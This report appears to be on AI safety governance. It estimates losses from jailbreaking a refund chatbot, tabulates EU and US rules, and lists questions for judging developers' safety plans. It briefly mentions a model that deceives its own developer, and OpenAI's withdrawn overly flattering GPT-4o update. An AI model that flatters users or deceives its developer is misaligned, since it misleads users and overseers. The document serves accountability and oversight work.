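If somebody posts a working trick online and 5,000 people try it, the company could lose $1.5 million, at $300 per fraudulent refund. Without that risk the budget would look excessive, because the 200 attempts a year could cost at most $60,000. A daily ceiling on automatic refunds would limit the loss at little cost. The chatbot normally approves up to about 274 refunds a day, so with a ceiling 20% higher, attackers could take roughly 55 extra refunds, or $16,500, before the system stopped and a person investigated. I would set that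 ceiling before paying for a second round of tests.

### What the law requires

The main rules concentrate on high-risk products and on the largest developers.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires that bears on resistance | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | Resilience to attacks such as data poisoning and manipulated inputs | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
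| EU AI Act, article 72 | The same providers | A plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life | The same dates |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Risk assessment, outside evaluation, monitoring and incident reports | The underlying duties began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement a year later |
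| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing; the fullest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of leading models | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
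| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary |

An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems have well over another year before article 15 requires any defence against poisoning or manipulated inputs. The travel company's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

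The code of practice is more demanding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, translates the code and SB 53 into commitments a developer might make in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with either. Under the draft, the developer fully reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model and its uses have not changed. It runs lighter tests at set points, such as before giving a model new tools. It also gives outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards and reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

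METR's draft always covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, and large-scale manipulation. A developer could address all four risks without considering refund fraud, stolen accounts, copying by competitors or protest. The draft includes a chapter on allocating resources, but none of the laws sets a minimum budget or headcount.

SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its other reportable incidents mostly involve death or injury, or a model that deceives its own developer. If a gang used a jailbroken model to steal one company's customer records, the developer would probably not have to report it, although ordinary laws on hacking and personal data would still apply.

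The companies' own policies do not reliably fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether a written policy required them to notify authorities about a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI said it had no such policy, Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share relevant information with governments where appropriate, and Z.ai reported a policy of notifying its regulator.

The White House accord is the newest and weakest rule. Nobody can enforce it in court, although an outside auditor could still be useful if the companies let it publish what it finds. Regulation seems to influence companies more than before. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations that said regulation had no influence on them fell from 17% to 12%.

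### Questions to put to a plan

Because the law leaves so much open, customers, journalists and investors have to ask for evidence themselves. These questions apply to developers and, with small changes, to deployers.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Who do you expect to resist this system, and why? | Dated profiles written before release, which include honest users who need the same help as attackers | "Bad actors" |
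| How hard did testers try to break the safeguards? | Hours, tries and budget allowed, and whether testers changed their attacks after each failure | A success rate with no number of tries |
| How many people work on this permanently? | Headcount by task, this year and last, without borrowed staff | "We doubled the team" |
| What share of your alarms is real, and how old is the oldest one nobody has checked? | A month of figures from the review queue | The detector's accuracy alone |
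| Can you switch off one feature or one group of users? | A report from the latest drill, with times | A plan that nobody has rehearsed |
| What happens to honest users whom you block? | The notice they see, and how many appeals succeed | The percentage of traffic affected |
| How can a stranger report a jailbreak? | Published terms, and the typical time to a repair | A general email address |
| Who can overrule the safety team? | The written rule, and an example of a release that the team delayed | "Safety is everyone's job" |
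| What will customers do if you withdraw the system? | Notice periods in the contract, and a tested substitute | "We have never had to" |
| Which incidents must you report, and to whom? | The published framework and a list of the authorities | "We comply with all applicable laws" |

Companies' survey answers about emergency drills need supporting evidence. The Institute's survey listed five parts of an emergency plan, including a tested way to restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours and a live drill in the past year. Z.ai claimed to have all five, although it has no published safety framework and got a D- overall. OpenAI described its procedures in general terms and cited its 2025 withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update. Anthropic mostly referred readers to its policy documents. OpenAI's answer is the easiest to check because the withdrawal was public.

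The index's reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. A company might reasonably want its chief executive to make the final decision, but outsiders can then ask how often the chief executive has gone against the group's advice.

Companies can fairly refuse to disclose information that would help an attacker, such as the exact score at which a classifier blocks a message or a list of jailbreaks that still work. Headcount, the date of the last drill and the number of successful appeals would be almost useless to an attacker. The age of the oldest unchecked alarm is more sensitive, since criminals could infer from a long queue that they have time, but a company could show that figure to an auditor or a large customer in confidence.
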